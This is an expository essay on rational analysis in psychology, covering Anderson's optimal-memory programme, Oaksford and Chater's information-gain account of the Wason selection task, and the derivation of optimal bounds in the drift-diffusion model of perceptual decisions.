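# Rational analysis of perception and decision: do optimal-policy models explain behaviour or only describe it?

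## What rational analysis is and what is in dispute

Rational analysis is a method in psychology and neuroscience for predicting behaviour. A researcher describes the goal and environment of a person or animal, works out mathematically what behaviour would best serve that goal in that environment, and compares the result with what the person or animal does. The method makes few assumptions about how the mind works. The psychologist John Anderson named it around 1990, and researchers have since applied it to memory, categorisation, reasoning, perception and choice. Its models often fit data well, but researchers disagree on whether a good fit shows how people and animals make decisions, why they make the ones they do, or neither.

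A simple perceptual task illustrates the difficulty. A person watches a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drift left or right while the rest jump randomly, and reports the direction of drift by looking at a target on that side. They can answer at any time. Watching longer provides more evidence but leaves less time for further trials. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) had four people do this task. Participants gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each error, and were told to earn as many points per minute as possible. The share of drifting dots varied unpredictably from none to about half.

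The researchers then calculated the optimal policy, which is the one with the highest expected payoff. A policy specifies an action for every situation the agent can be in. Here it specifies whether to keep looking, answer left or answer right, given the evidence so far and the time elapsed. The optimal policy requires less evidence for an answer as a trial goes on, because a long trial is probably a hard one. The four participants also settled for less evidence as time passed, and they earned about 99% of the points per minute that the optimal policy would have earned.

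The details of the calculation make it less clear that these people were following the optimal policy. Kira and colleagues computed a separate optimum for each person from that person's sensitivity to motion and average delay in seeing and responding, and they estimated both quantities from the same data. The curves that closely fit the choices and response times come from a looser model than the optimal policy, a version of the drift-diffusion model in which noisy evidence adds up until it reaches one of two bounds. The researchers inferred the height of those bounds from the response times, not from the optimal policy. The bounds had a different shape for each of the four people, yet all four did almost as well as possible, which suggests that rather different stopping rules can perform nearly equally well.

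Other work compares policies with behaviour more directly. *Reward Optimization in the Primate Brain* (Huang and Rao, 2013) derived a policy for the dot task from an observer's beliefs and rewards alone, and compared it with animals' accuracy and reaction times. Even when such a policy matches the data, it remains unclear what we have learned about the decider.

### Anderson's programme

Anderson had spent fifteen years building cognitive architectures, which are proposals for the fixed machinery of the mind, before turning to the environment instead. Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, argued that the findings which supporters of each architecture cited in its favour revealed little about the inside of the head and a good deal about the world people live in. The paper set out a procedure with six steps:

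1. Specify precisely the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Make only minimal assumptions about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that is optimal given the goals, environment and costs.
5. Check the predictions against the experimental literature.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and repeat.

On Anderson's account, the theory lies in the assumptions about goals, environment and costs, and everything else follows from them. The procedure rests on what Anderson called the principle of rationality, that cognition always works to make the organism's behaviour as well adapted as possible. Anderson treated this principle as an empirical hypothesis to be judged by its predictions, and did not justify it by natural selection because evolution often fails to optimise.

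Memory was the main worked example. Its goal is to supply the facts that a person needs at the moment. Each memory A has some probability P(A) of being needed now. Failing to retrieve a needed memory has a cost C_R, and retrieving a useless one has a cost C_P. The best procedure is to consider memories in order, the most probable first, and to stop when

P(A) × C_R < (1 − P(A)) × C_P.

If missing a memory is twenty times as bad as a wasted retrieval, the search should end once the next candidate's chance of being needed, P(A), falls below 1 in 21. Nobody could follow people around and record which facts they used, so Anderson estimated P(A) by borrowing a statistical model of library loans, in which books differ in popularity and become less popular with age. He used this model to derive both the gradual improvement of recall with practice and its decline with time.

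The same analysis covers a finding that Anderson had earlier explained by a mechanism. The more facts people have learned about a lawyer, the more slowly they recognise any one of them, such as that the lawyer is in the park. In Anderson's architecture ACT*, this happened because activation spreading from the concept "lawyer" was divided among more links. The rational analysis explains the slowing without activation. If someone knows n facts about the lawyer, each has about a 1 in n chance of being needed when they hear "lawyer", and people should be slower to retrieve memories that are less likely to be needed. Anderson had earlier run an experiment that varied how often each fact was tested, which separated the effect of this probability from that of the number of facts. Recognition speed depended on the probability. Anderson allowed that spreading activation might be how the mind computes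 the probability, but held that the real explanation lay outside the head.

Much of this had precedents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea that behaviour fits the structure of the environment to the perceptual psychologists Egon Brunswik and James Gibson. Zoologists had already used optimal foraging theory to derive the best way for an animal to search for food from assumptions about where the food is. Anderson drew most directly on the vision scientist David Marr, who had argued that an algorithm is easier to understand by studying the problem it solves than the machinery that runs it.

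By the time Anderson published *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), rational analysis covered categorisation, causal inference and problem solving as well as memory. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he had argued that infinitely many mechanisms can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, so "identifying the behavioral function will not identify the mechanism". Rational analysis appealed partly because it seemed to avoid this old problem, since a theory about goals and environments would not require choosing among those mechanisms.

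In an early review of the book, an economist and a cognitive psychologist doubted that the obstacle had gone away. To derive an optimum, Anderson had to assume limits such as a small short-term memory or a search that takes one item at a time, and these are claims about mechanisms. The reviewers also complained that the memory model produced learning and forgetting curves of the right shape only after careful tuning of an extended version of the library model. This complaint is serious for the whole method, because if the predictions come mostly from the auxiliary assumptions, a good fit is little evidence that people are optimal.

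### Beliefs, payoffs and the decision to stop

Most rational analyses compute the optimum with probability theory, and a reduced version of the dot task is enough to show the ingredients. Suppose the dots drift right on 60% of trials and left on 40%. These figures are the prior, the belief one should hold before seeing anything. The person now catches a brief glimpse in which the dots seem to go left. Such a glimpse occurs on 75% of leftward trials and on 25% of rightward ones; these are the likelihoods, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes's rule combines the two into a posterior, the belief one should hold afterwards:

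P(left | glimpse) = (0.40 × 0.75) / (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25) = 0.30 / 0.45 = 2/3.

The glimpse has turned a mild expectation of rightward motion into a two-thirds belief in leftward motion.

Choosing an action requires utilities as well as beliefs. Utilities are numbers that measure how good or bad each outcome is. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, answering "left" has an expected value of 2/3 − 1/3, or a third of a point, and answering "right" has an expected value of minus a third. If a correct "right" earns four points instead, the expected value of answering "right" rises to 4 × 1/3 − 2/3, or two-thirds of a point. "Right" is then the better answer, even though the dots are still more likely to be going left.

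The person could also look again. If a second glimpse of the same quality agreed with the first, the person's belief in "left" would rise to 6/7. If it disagreed, the belief would fall to 2/5 and "right" would become the better answer. Under the original payoffs, the second glimpse would raise the expected value of the answer from a third of a point to a half, so it is worthwhile whenever the time it takes reduces the payoff by less than a sixth of a point.

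### Levels of analysis and mechanisms

A person can do the task without doing that arithmetic. Researchers usually explain this with Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. For the dot task, "earn the most points per minute from noisy evidence" belongs to the computational level. "Keep a running total and answer when it reaches a bound" is an algorithm, and an account of which neurons hold the total would describe its implementation.

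Many algorithms can perform the same function. The entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A system could compute every expected value and compare them. It could use a heuristic, a simple rule that ignores part of the available information, such as choosing the option with the highest payoff under the most likely outcome. Or it could imagine a few possible outcomes and average them. In the reduced dot task with equal payoffs, the full calculation and the heuristic give the same answer on every trial, so no record of choices could distinguish them. When a correct "right" earns four points, their answers differ because the heuristic still answers "left".

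Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, use an analogy from Marr to illustrate how an optimum can help explain behaviour that nobody calculated. Aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, even though birds don't know any aerodynamics. Similarly, they write, the optimal behaviour function is "an explanatory tool, not part of an agent's cognitive equipment". They add that a full explanation would still need an account of the algorithms. Many Bayesian modellers likewise defend their models by placing them at the computational level, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) observe, though philosophers disagree about exactly what that level covers.

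Rational analysis gives teleological explanations, which explain a behaviour by the function it serves and leave open the steps that produce it. Norris and Cutler (2021), in *More why, less how*, defend such explanations as a starting point. They assume only provisionally that people are optimal, so that departures from the optimum can point to whatever else limits performance.

A mechanistic account, by contrast, has to identify what produces the phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), most philosophers of the subject now accept a minimal definition: the mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for it. In the greenhouse effect, for example, the parts are the sun, the earth's surface and the atmosphere, and the activities are radiating and absorbing.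 Cognitive scientists often describe a series of computational tasks that lead from stimulus to response without saying how the brain performs them, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation notes. Such a description can still be mechanistic if its terms correspond to something real. A model with a running total and a bound is a mechanistic account of the dot task only if something in the person adds up evidence and something ends the process when there is enough.

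### Three claims in one sentence

"People follow the optimal policy" can therefore mean several things, and papers do not always say which.

The most modest claim is that people behave as the optimal policy prescribes in the task tested. Researchers test this by comparing people's choices, response times or earnings with those of the policy, preferably one computed without using the behaviour it is meant to predict. The 99% figure from the dot experiment is evidence of this sort. People do not always match the policy, however. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) reports three experiments with a similar task and analyses data from 341 people. Every group was more cautious than the policy that maximises reward rate, the average reward earned per unit of time.

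A tracking claim is the stronger claim that behaviour would change with the optimal policy if the task changed. A match in one task cannot establish this, because a person with a fixed habit will look optimal wherever that habit is best. Taylor and colleagues raise this worry about earlier studies that found near-optimal behaviour. The designs of those studies favoured caution, so participants may have been close to the optimum "by default, rather than by choice". In their own third experiment, they removed an extra one-second delay after errors, which made a faster policy optimal. The new participants were further from the optimum than participants in their earlier experiments had been.

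Kira and colleagues found more flexibility. Halfway through the experiment, without telling the participants, they began to cancel some trials on which the participant was slow. The optimal bounds dropped, and so did the bounds inferred from all four participants. Showing that people track the optimum requires manipulations like this, with the new optimum calculated for comparison.

A correspondence claim is that the steps inside the decider that produce the behaviour correspond to the quantities in the policy, such as the posterior or the cost of time. Behaviour that tracks the policy well is not enough to establish this. Three of the four participants in the dot experiment sped up directly after a cancelled trial, and their response times then lengthened again over the following trials without a cancellation. Someone who hurried for a while after each cancellation could produce that pattern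 without representing points per minute. A fitted bound does not directly reveal the steps either. Such fits need many trials, as *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* points out, so they mainly describe a rule averaged over trials, which may differ from the rule used on any one of them. Support for correspondence would have to come from measurements of internal signals, interventions on them, or some feature of behaviour that rival algorithms would not produce.

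Correspondence can also hold where matching fails. A person might update beliefs exactly as Bayes's rule prescribes and weigh them against the loss from taking longer, but underestimate that loss. That person would represent every quantity in the policy but set one to the wrong value, and so would answer too slowly and earn less than the optimum.

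## Stating the goal and the environment

Whether people match or track the optimal policy depends on which policy counts as optimal, and the researcher settles most of that when stating the problem. This is fairly easy in the dot task, because the experimenters wrote the program that moves the dots and told participants what would earn points. The environment and the goal are therefore both documented, although some participants may also have cared about something else, such as avoiding mistakes. Everyday memory and reasoning have no such documentation, so the researcher has to say what they are for and describe the environment in which people use them. The researcher can either measure that environment or assume something plausible about it. Researchers have measured it for memory, but the best-known rational analysis of reasoning relies on an assumption.

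### How likely is a memory to be useful?

Anderson's rule for when to stop searching memory is useless without a figure for each memory's need probability, the chance that the person needs it now. In the 1988 paper, Anderson estimated it from the memory's past use and from the cues in the present situation. In the form of odds, the two simply multiply:

odds of need = (odds given past use) × (for each cue, how much likelier the cue is when the memory is needed than when it is not).

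The facts about the lawyer concerned the cues. For practice and forgetting, which concern past use, the analysis needs real-world evidence of how well past use predicts future use, because this can't be worked out by reasoning alone.

Anderson at first based his description of the environment on a model of library borrowing. In this model, a book's borrowing rate starts at a level set by its desirability and decays exponentially, and loans happen at random at the current rate. From these assumptions Anderson derived the probability that someone will now need an item that entered the system t days ago and has been used n times since. This probability rises linearly with n and falls with t.

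Anderson and Milson (1989) extended the model by letting desirability rise as well as fall, and by letting some items fluctuate more than others. This helped the model account for the spacing effect, the finding that after a long delay people remember something better if their earlier encounters with it were spread out. In the extended model, an item used several times in a short period long ago was probably of passing interest, so it is unlikely to be needed again.

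Herbert Simon, who had long studied how people decide with limited information and time, objected that auxiliary assumptions of this kind were producing the predictions. The objection has some force, because libraries differ from minds, and a modeller who can choose a distribution of desirability, a rate of ageing and a degree of fluctuation has a lot of room to reproduce the curves that memory experiments had already found. Anderson's 1988 paper contained the start of a reply, that assumptions about the world outside the head can be checked independently, though someone still had to check them.

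### Counting words in headlines

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler accepted that the library model was only an argument by analogy, and thought that its formal apparatus had obscured how directly memory resembles the environment. As substitutes for a full record of the demands on people's memories, they counted words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, words that adults said to young children, and the senders of the email Anderson received between 1985 and 1989. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to remember who that is to decide whether to read the article, so each appearance of the name counts as one demand on memory.

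For the headlines, they recorded how often and how recently each word had appeared over 100 days, and whether it appeared on day 101. "Reagan", for example, appeared 52 times in one 100-day period. Of the words that appeared 52 times, the share that appeared again on day 101 estimates the need probability of a memory that has been used 52 times.

The chance of future use was roughly proportional to past frequency. A word that had appeared on 20 of the last 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing on the next. For speech to children the chance was about three-quarters of the past proportion, and for email about nine-tenths. New words and new correspondents account for the shortfall.

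The comparison with forgetting needs a little mathematics. Many psychologists had expected forgetting to be exponential, like radioactive decay, so that a memory loses the same fraction of its remaining strength in every hour. Under a power function it loses the same fraction each time the delay doubles, which makes forgetting fast at first and then very slow. Anderson and Schooler went back to the data of Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s measured how much effort a person saves when relearning a list of nonsense syllables. With T as the delay in hours, the savings were close to

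savings = 47.56 × T^(−0.126) per cent.

This gives about 48% after an hour, 32% after a day and 21% after a month. An exponential curve fits these data badly.

Anderson and Schooler found that the environment follows the same kind of curve as human forgetting. The odds that a word would appear in the next day's headlines fell as a power function of the number of days since it last appeared, with an exponent of 0.73. Speech to children and email also followed power functions, with exponents of 0.77 and 0.83, and an exponential function fitted none of the three. They also found a counterpart of the spacing effect in words that had occurred exactly twice in 100 days. Soon after the second occurrence, a word was more likely to recur if the two occurrences had been close together. After a long gap, it was more likely to recur if they had been far apart. People's recall shows the same reversal.

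The curves match only in shape. When the time since a word last appeared in a headline doubles, its odds of reappearing fall by about 40%, but when the delay in Ebbinghaus's experiment doubles, savings fall by only about 8%. Anderson and Schooler did not expect the exponents to agree. They argued that, if most memories are very rarely needed and the mind's estimates of need are somewhat noisy, a power function in the odds of need produces a power function in speed and recall, with an exponent that may differ. Part of Simon's complaint therefore still holds, because predicting behaviour from the environment still depends on assumptions that nobody had measured. But the predicted shape could have been wrong, because if the odds of a word reappearing had fallen exponentially with time, the analysis would have predicted a forgetting curve that people do not have.

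The strength of this evidence depends on whether forgetting follows a power function. In *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, Radvansky, Parra and Doolen (2024) fitted five functions to human data from 256 papers and were surprised to find that the power function was not most often the best fit. Logarithmic and linear functions and an exponential in the square root of time each did well across more data sets. The simple exponential was not among the five, so the result does not support it. The survey also scored memory as the proportion correct, which cannot exceed 100%, and Anderson and Schooler had warned that a scale with a ceiling can hide a power function. The many data sets in which memory stayed level or improved are harder to explain, since a steady decline in need gives no reason to expect either.

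The environmental curve is an average over many words. *Beyond Word Frequency*, a statistical study of how words recur in texts, found that individual words follow different curves between a power law and an exponential, depending on how closely each word is tied to its context. A rational analysis of memory for one kind of word might therefore need a different curve from the one for headlines as a whole.

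### Coincidence or adaptation

Two curves can have the same shape for unrelated reasons. Anderson and Schooler believed that memory has its form because the environment has the same form, but they acknowledged that someone could still argue the correlation was accidental. One test would be to change the need probability, which is the probability that a memory will be needed, and see whether forgetting changes.

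Richard Anderson, Tweney and colleagues (1997) did this in the laboratory in *Need probability affects retention*. Twenty students read three numbers aloud, read out distracting numbers for 1 to 16 seconds, and then either had to recall the original three or saw a message that there was no test. The chance of a test rose with the delay for some students, from 29% after one second to 100% after sixteen, and fell from 100% to 29% for the others. Students forgot faster when tests became less likely with delay. A second experiment, with thirty students, compared the falling schedule with a constant one. The effect was similar but weaker, and appeared only late in the session.

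Forgetting does seem to respond to need within half an hour, but only to a limited extent. Even the students for whom a test became more likely with time remembered less as time passed, and their forgetting still followed a power function. This may reflect a lifetime of ordinary experience, adjusted only slightly during the experiment. Alternatively, need may affect how steep the forgetting curve is while something else determines its shape. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

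### What larger records changed

The headline counts were too small for exact predictions about particular experiments. In *The environmental basis of memory*, Anderson, Betts and colleagues (2023) analysed two much larger sets of text, one of tweets from popular sources and one of comments on popular sections of Reddit. The two sets had very similar statistics, which agreed with the earlier counts.

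The researchers tested several existing mathematical models of memory on the larger records, and none predicted well which words would recur. They then built a new model based on Anderson and Milson's, which did better on the words and on a wide variety of experiments that measured recall and speed of retrieval. An important addition was a variable they called range, the span of time over which an item occurs. A word that appears five times in one week has the same frequency as one that appears five times over three months, but a much smaller range.

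The 2023 researchers discovered from the tweets and comments, rather than from memory experiments, that range matters, and a model that included range predicted behaviour better. This goes further towards answering Simon than the original match of curves did, because in 1991 the researchers already knew the forgetting curve and looked for something in the world that resembled it. The 2023 model was still a new one, though, and the abstract idea that memory is optimal did not determine its form.

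Researchers have since used the same records to predict the results of experiments in advance. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?*, a conference talk, describes an algorithm that predicts how quickly people will recognise an item when new and old items arrive in a continuous stream. It combines the Twitter and Reddit statistics with a rule for the best relation between an item's probability and its speed of retrieval. According to Omnicuris' *Environmental patterns predict memory performance*, a summary of a February 2026 paper by Anderson and colleagues, how easily people recognised words correlated highly with the probabilities from the environment. The researchers tested natural, random and evenly spaced orders of presentation.

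### The selection task

The rational analysis of reasoning developed differently. Its main example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 2 and 7. The experimenter states a rule, "if there is a vowel on one side, then there is an even number on the other", and asks participants which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

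The rule has the form "if p, then q", so the A is the p card, the K is not-p, the 2 is q and the 7 is not-q. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the logical choice is to turn the A and the 7. In an early set of results, 46% of people chose the A and the 2, 33% chose the A alone, and 4% chose the A and the 7. Many psychologists and philosophers took this as evidence that people are bad at reasoning.

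Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, proposed that people were solving a different problem. On their account, people choose cards much as a scientist chooses experiments, to learn whether p and q are connected in general. Their example was the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. It is worth asking someone who has eaten tripe how they feel. It is also worth asking someone who feels sick whether they have eaten tripe, because a yes would support the hypothesis. Finding that someone who feels well has eaten tripe would refute the hypothesis, but most people who feel well haven't eaten any, so asking them will usually tell us little. Asking people who haven't eaten tripe how they feel doesn't help test the hypothesis.

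To make this exact, Oaksford and Chater supposed that people compare two hypotheses. Under the first, the rule holds, and every p comes with a q. Under the second, p and q are independent. They measured uncertainty in bits, using the standard formula from information theory:

uncertainty = −Σ P(hypothesis) × log₂ P(hypothesis).

Someone who thinks two hypotheses are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, and someone who is sure which is true has none. A card's expected information gain is how much turning it over would reduce this uncertainty, averaged over what might be on the back.

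Suppose a person thinks the rule "if p then q" is as likely to hold as not, and that one card in ten has p. If the rule holds, q occurs on every card with p and on 20% of the others. If it does not hold, q occurs on 20% of cards, whether or not they have p.

The p card has a 60% chance of having q on the back, the average of 100% and 20%. Finding q would raise belief in the rule from 1/2 to 5/6 and leave 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Finding not-q would refute the rule and leave no uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.65, or 0.39 bits, so the expected gain is 0.61 bits.

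For the q card, the chance of finding p on the back is about 36% if the rule holds and 10% if it does not. Finding p would raise belief in the rule to 78%, and finding not-p would lower it to 42%. The expected information gain from turning the card is 0.07 bits.

A p on the back of the not-q card would refute the rule. The chance of finding one is 10% if p and q are independent and zero if the rule holds, which makes 5% overall. In the other 95% of cases, belief in the rule rises only from 50% to about 53%. The expected information gain is 0.05 bits. Turning over the not-p card provides no information, because q is equally likely to be on the back under both hypotheses.

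The gain is largest for p, followed by q, not-q and not-p, and people choose p most often, then q, then not-q. So the popular answer looks sensible, given the right goal and these probabilities.

### Everything depends on rarity

Other probabilities give a different answer. If half of all cards have p, a card showing not-q has a good chance of being a counterexample, so its gain rises to 0.31 bits, while the q card's is only 0.09. With the other figures unchanged, the not-q card has the higher gain once p is on more than about 18% of cards. Oaksford and Chater therefore had to assume that people treat both p and q as rare, which they called the rarity assumption.

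The table shows results from their 1994 equations for four cases, all with equal initial belief in the two hypotheses. The last two cases treat every letter and every digit as equally common.

| Case | Chance of p | Chance of q without p | Gain from p card | Gain from q card | Gain from not-q card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p rare | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| p common | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
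| "If A, then 2" | 1/26 | 1/10 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| "If vowel, then even number" | 5/26 | 1/2 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In *Optimal data selection* (2003), Oaksford and Chater defended the rarity assumption for rules like "if A, then 2" with the figures 1/26 and 1/10. The assumption looks reasonable for such rules, but much less so for the rule about vowels and even numbers. Someone who took that rule at face value should prefer the 7 to the 2, which is also the logically correct choice. To explain why people still choose the 2, the analysis needs the further assumption that they carry over expectations from ordinary life, where the things that rules are about tend to be rare.

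The rarity assumption may well be true, since words pick out narrow categories. Most things are not dogs, and most people have not eaten tripe today. But Poyhonen (2016), in *What, when and how do rational analysis models explain?*, points out that Oaksford and Chater supported rarity with plausible considerations like this one and did not try to measure how often p and q occur in any relevant environment. In their 1994 paper, Oaksford and Chater acknowledged that a good fit provides only an organising framework for describing behaviour, and that whether the behaviour is rational depends on whether the analysis describes the environment adequately.

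Several critics attacked the model on other grounds. Jonathan Evans and David Over argued that it used the wrong measure of information and could not account for some published results, including experiments by Kris Kirby that varied the probabilities. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater answered that an equivalent measure avoids the first problem and that a modified model accounts for the results. By 2003 they had revised the model again to allow the rule to have exceptions. For example, a car may fail to start even though someone has turned the key. They also made q equally common under both hypotheses, which as a side effect makes the not-p card slightly informative. Oaksford and Chater concluded that some version of their account still explained the task better than its rivals did.

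The approach can accommodate these objections, but each accommodation involves a new choice about how to state the problem. The revised model still predicts a preference for the q card only if p and q are rare, so the revisions do not close the original gap in the evidence.

### The goal is an assumption too

Even with the right probabilities, the popular answer is optimal only for a particular goal. Experimenters usually ask about the four cards alone. In that case the 2 is irrelevant, because neither a vowel nor a consonant on its back would break the rule. The 2 becomes informative when the question is about a larger population from which the four cards are a sample. The psychologist Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis of the task agrees with logic, and that Oaksford and Chater had made unjustifiable psychological assumptions. They maintained in *Rational explanation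 of the selection task* that their model made sense both as a standard of good reasoning and as psychology. Bayes's rule applies equally well to either question, so it cannot be used to settle the disagreement.

A person who wanted only information, and lost nothing by turning cards, should turn the 7 as well as the A and the 2, because its expected gain is above zero. To explain why most people leave the 7 alone, a model must assume either that turning a card has some disadvantage or that the chance of selecting a card depends on the gains from the others. The 2003 model makes the second assumption. It divides each card's gain by the total for all four and converts the result into a probability of selection with an S-shaped curve. Masasi Hattori had estimated the two constants in this curve from earlier results on the selection task. The ranking of the cards therefore comes from the stated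 goal and environment, but the predicted percentages depend partly on data about people's choices.

Some participants give the logical answer, and they tend to have higher IQs. This is awkward for the view that the popular answer is the rational one. Oaksford and Chater suggested that these participants have learned explicit rules of logic, whereas information gain describes the quick, unconscious reasoning that most people use most of the time. On this view, both groups may be reasoning well but answering different questions.

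### Choosing assumptions after seeing the data

Simon's objection applies more strongly here than it does to memory. The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis later called many such models just-so stories, in which the theorist makes up an environment to fit the data. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges that most rational analyses lack hard evidence that they describe people's real surroundings, and that they tend to reconstruct results experimenters already had. It mentions an exception from memory research, a 1997 prediction of how a helpful cue and a recent encounter should combine when people complete word fragments.

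Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis extended the complaint in 2013 to probabilistic models of thought in general. They accused researchers of choosing tasks selectively, so that the published successes gave too favourable a picture, and of adjusting the models after the fact. Noah Goodman and colleagues replied that the criticisms of individual models were useful to consider but did not reveal a systematic fault in the approach. Both sides can be right about some of the cases. A few selected failures do not refute the method, and a long list of good fits supports it only weakly if each fit relied on its own assumptions about what people want and expect. Theorists have also proved that different combinations of beliefs and goals can make exactly the same behaviour optimal, which makes the problem worse.

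Measuring the environment independently reduces this freedom. For the selection task, a researcher could collect the conditional statements that people make and hear, and count how often the "if" part and the "then" part are true of the things they describe. If both were usually rare, the case for Oaksford and Chater's account would be much stronger. If they were often common, people's tendency to choose the q card would need another explanation. Poyhonen notes that many rational analyses use no measurements of the environment, and also recommends comparing people with the model across a range of environments.

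## Deriving the optimal policy

Once a researcher has stated the goal and the environment, finding the optimal policy is a mathematical problem. In the simplest version of the dot task, where every trial is equally hard, the problem has a short, exact solution. If difficulty varies from trial to trial, the optimal policy takes a different form, and finding it usually requires a computer.

### Adding up the evidence

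In the reduced dot task, 75% of glimpses were correct, so a leftward glimpse is three times as likely when the dots drift left as when they drift right. By Bayes's rule, each leftward glimpse multiplies the odds of "left" by three, and each rightward glimpse divides them by three. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log-likelihood ratio of a glimpse is the logarithm of how many times likelier the glimpse is under one hypothesis than under the other. Here it is +1.10 for a leftward glimpse and −1.10 for a rightward one, and

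log odds after the evidence = log odds before it + sum of the log-likelihood ratios.

In the earlier example, the log odds of "left" start at −0.41, and two leftward glimpses raise them to 0.69 and then 1.79, which match the beliefs of 2/3 and 6/7. The person can forget the individual glimpses and remember only the total.

In the 1940s the statisticians Abraham Wald and George Barnard used this total to decide when to stop collecting data. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the observer sets a bound for each hypothesis, one above zero and one below. They keep observing until the total reaches a bound, then accept the hypothesis for that bound.

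Suppose left and right are equally common, and the observer stops when one direction leads by two glimpses. The odds are then nine to one in favour of that direction, so 10% of the answers are wrong, and the observer needs 3.2 glimpses on average. An observer who always took the same number of glimpses and went with the majority would need five to do almost as well (10.4% wrong). The sequential test is quicker because it stops early when the first glimpses agree.

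Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no procedure needs fewer observations on average than this sequential test, whichever hypothesis is true, unless it wrongly rejects at least one of the hypotheses more often. The theorem covers a choice between two hypotheses, each of which fixes the probability of every possible observation, and it requires the observations to be independent. The result concerns averages, so on a particular trial the test may well take longer than another procedure.

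For any goal that favours speed at a given accuracy, the theorem lets the researcher search only for the best bounds instead of through all possible policies, though it does not determine where those bounds should be. For example, if the goal is to earn points quickly, a sequential test with the same error rates as any other policy is at least as fast, so it earns at least as much.

The optimal policy depends on the task. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, distinguishes tasks in which people choose when to answer from those in which the experimenter chooses for them. When the experimenter chooses, the best policy needs no bound, and the person gives whichever answer the total evidence favours at that time. Zhang also points out that simple addition may stop being optimal if the quality of the evidence changes during a trial, because the more reliable evidence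 should then count for more.

### The drift-diffusion model

Moving dots supply evidence continuously, so it can be divided into ever shorter and more numerous observations. In that limit, Wald's test becomes the drift-diffusion model. The running total of evidence moves towards the correct bound at an average speed, the drift, while noise pushes it randomly up and down. If the noise is normally distributed, the total of the raw evidence is proportional to the total of the log-likelihood ratios, so someone who adds up the raw evidence is carrying out Wald's test in different units. Psychologists have used the model since the 1960s to describe response times and errors.

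Two quantities determine how the model performs when the bounds are equally far from the starting point:

- a = (drift/noise)², which measures the quality of the evidence per second
- z = bound/drift, the number of seconds the total would take to reach the bound if there were no noise

When the total reaches a bound, the log odds that the answer is correct are 2az. The odds are therefore e^(2az) to one, and

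error rate = 1/(1 + e^(2az)).

The mean decision time follows from where the total ends up. It finishes at the correct bound on most trials and at the wrong one on the rest, so its average final position is the bound multiplied by (1 − 2 × error rate). Since it moves at the drift rate on average, dividing by the drift gives the time:

mean decision time = z × (1 − 2 × error rate) = z·tanh(az).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as az grows. A higher bound reduces errors but lengthens decisions, and the formulas give exactly how large each effect is.

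### The bound that earns the most

To choose a bound, the researcher needs a goal. Suppose the goal is to maximise reward rate, each correct answer earns one reward, and errors carry no penalty. Let D be all the time in a trial that the person doesn't spend deciding, such as the time to see the dots, to move the eyes and to wait for the next trial. Then

reward rate = (1 − error rate)/(mean decision time + D).

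Substituting the two formulas gives the average time it takes to earn one reward:

1/reward rate = z + D + (D − z)e^(−2az).

This is shortest where its slope with respect to z is zero, which gives the condition that Holmes, Shea-Brown and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Decisions*, set out:

e^(2az) − 1 = 2a(D − z).

As z increases, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls, so there is exactly one best bound.

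With a = 1 per second and D = 2 seconds, the condition becomes e^(2z) + 2z = 5, and trial and error gives z ≈ 0.65. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) gives an exact formula using the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w. In the present notation, the formula is z = D + [1 − W(e^(2aD+1))]/(2a), which gives 0.653. The table compares this bound with others.

| Bound z (seconds) | Error rate | Mean decision time (seconds) | Rewards per second |
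|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 35% | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 21% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 1.00 | 12% | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 1.50 | 5% | 1.36 | 0.28 |
| 2.00 | 2% | 1.93 | 0.25 |

An observer who follows the optimal policy here is wrong on about one trial in five. An observer who is right 98% of the time earns no more than one who guesses at once, because the extra accuracy takes so long. The reward rate also changes slowly near its peak. Raising the bound from 0.65 to 1.00 loses just under 4% of the rewards, while lowering it by the same amount loses almost 7%, so being somewhat too cautious loses fewer rewards than being somewhat too hasty.

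The best bound depends on how long the person has to wait between decisions. If D is one second instead of two, the bound falls to about 0.40 and the error rate rises to 31%. With no wait, the best policy is to guess immediately, because a wrong guess doesn't delay the next trial. If each error adds a delay, Holmes and colleagues' condition has the same form, with the extra delay added to D. A one-second delay after errors would raise the best bound in the example from 0.65 to 0.84 and reduce errors to 16%. This is why a faster policy became optimal when Taylor and colleagues removed such a delay.

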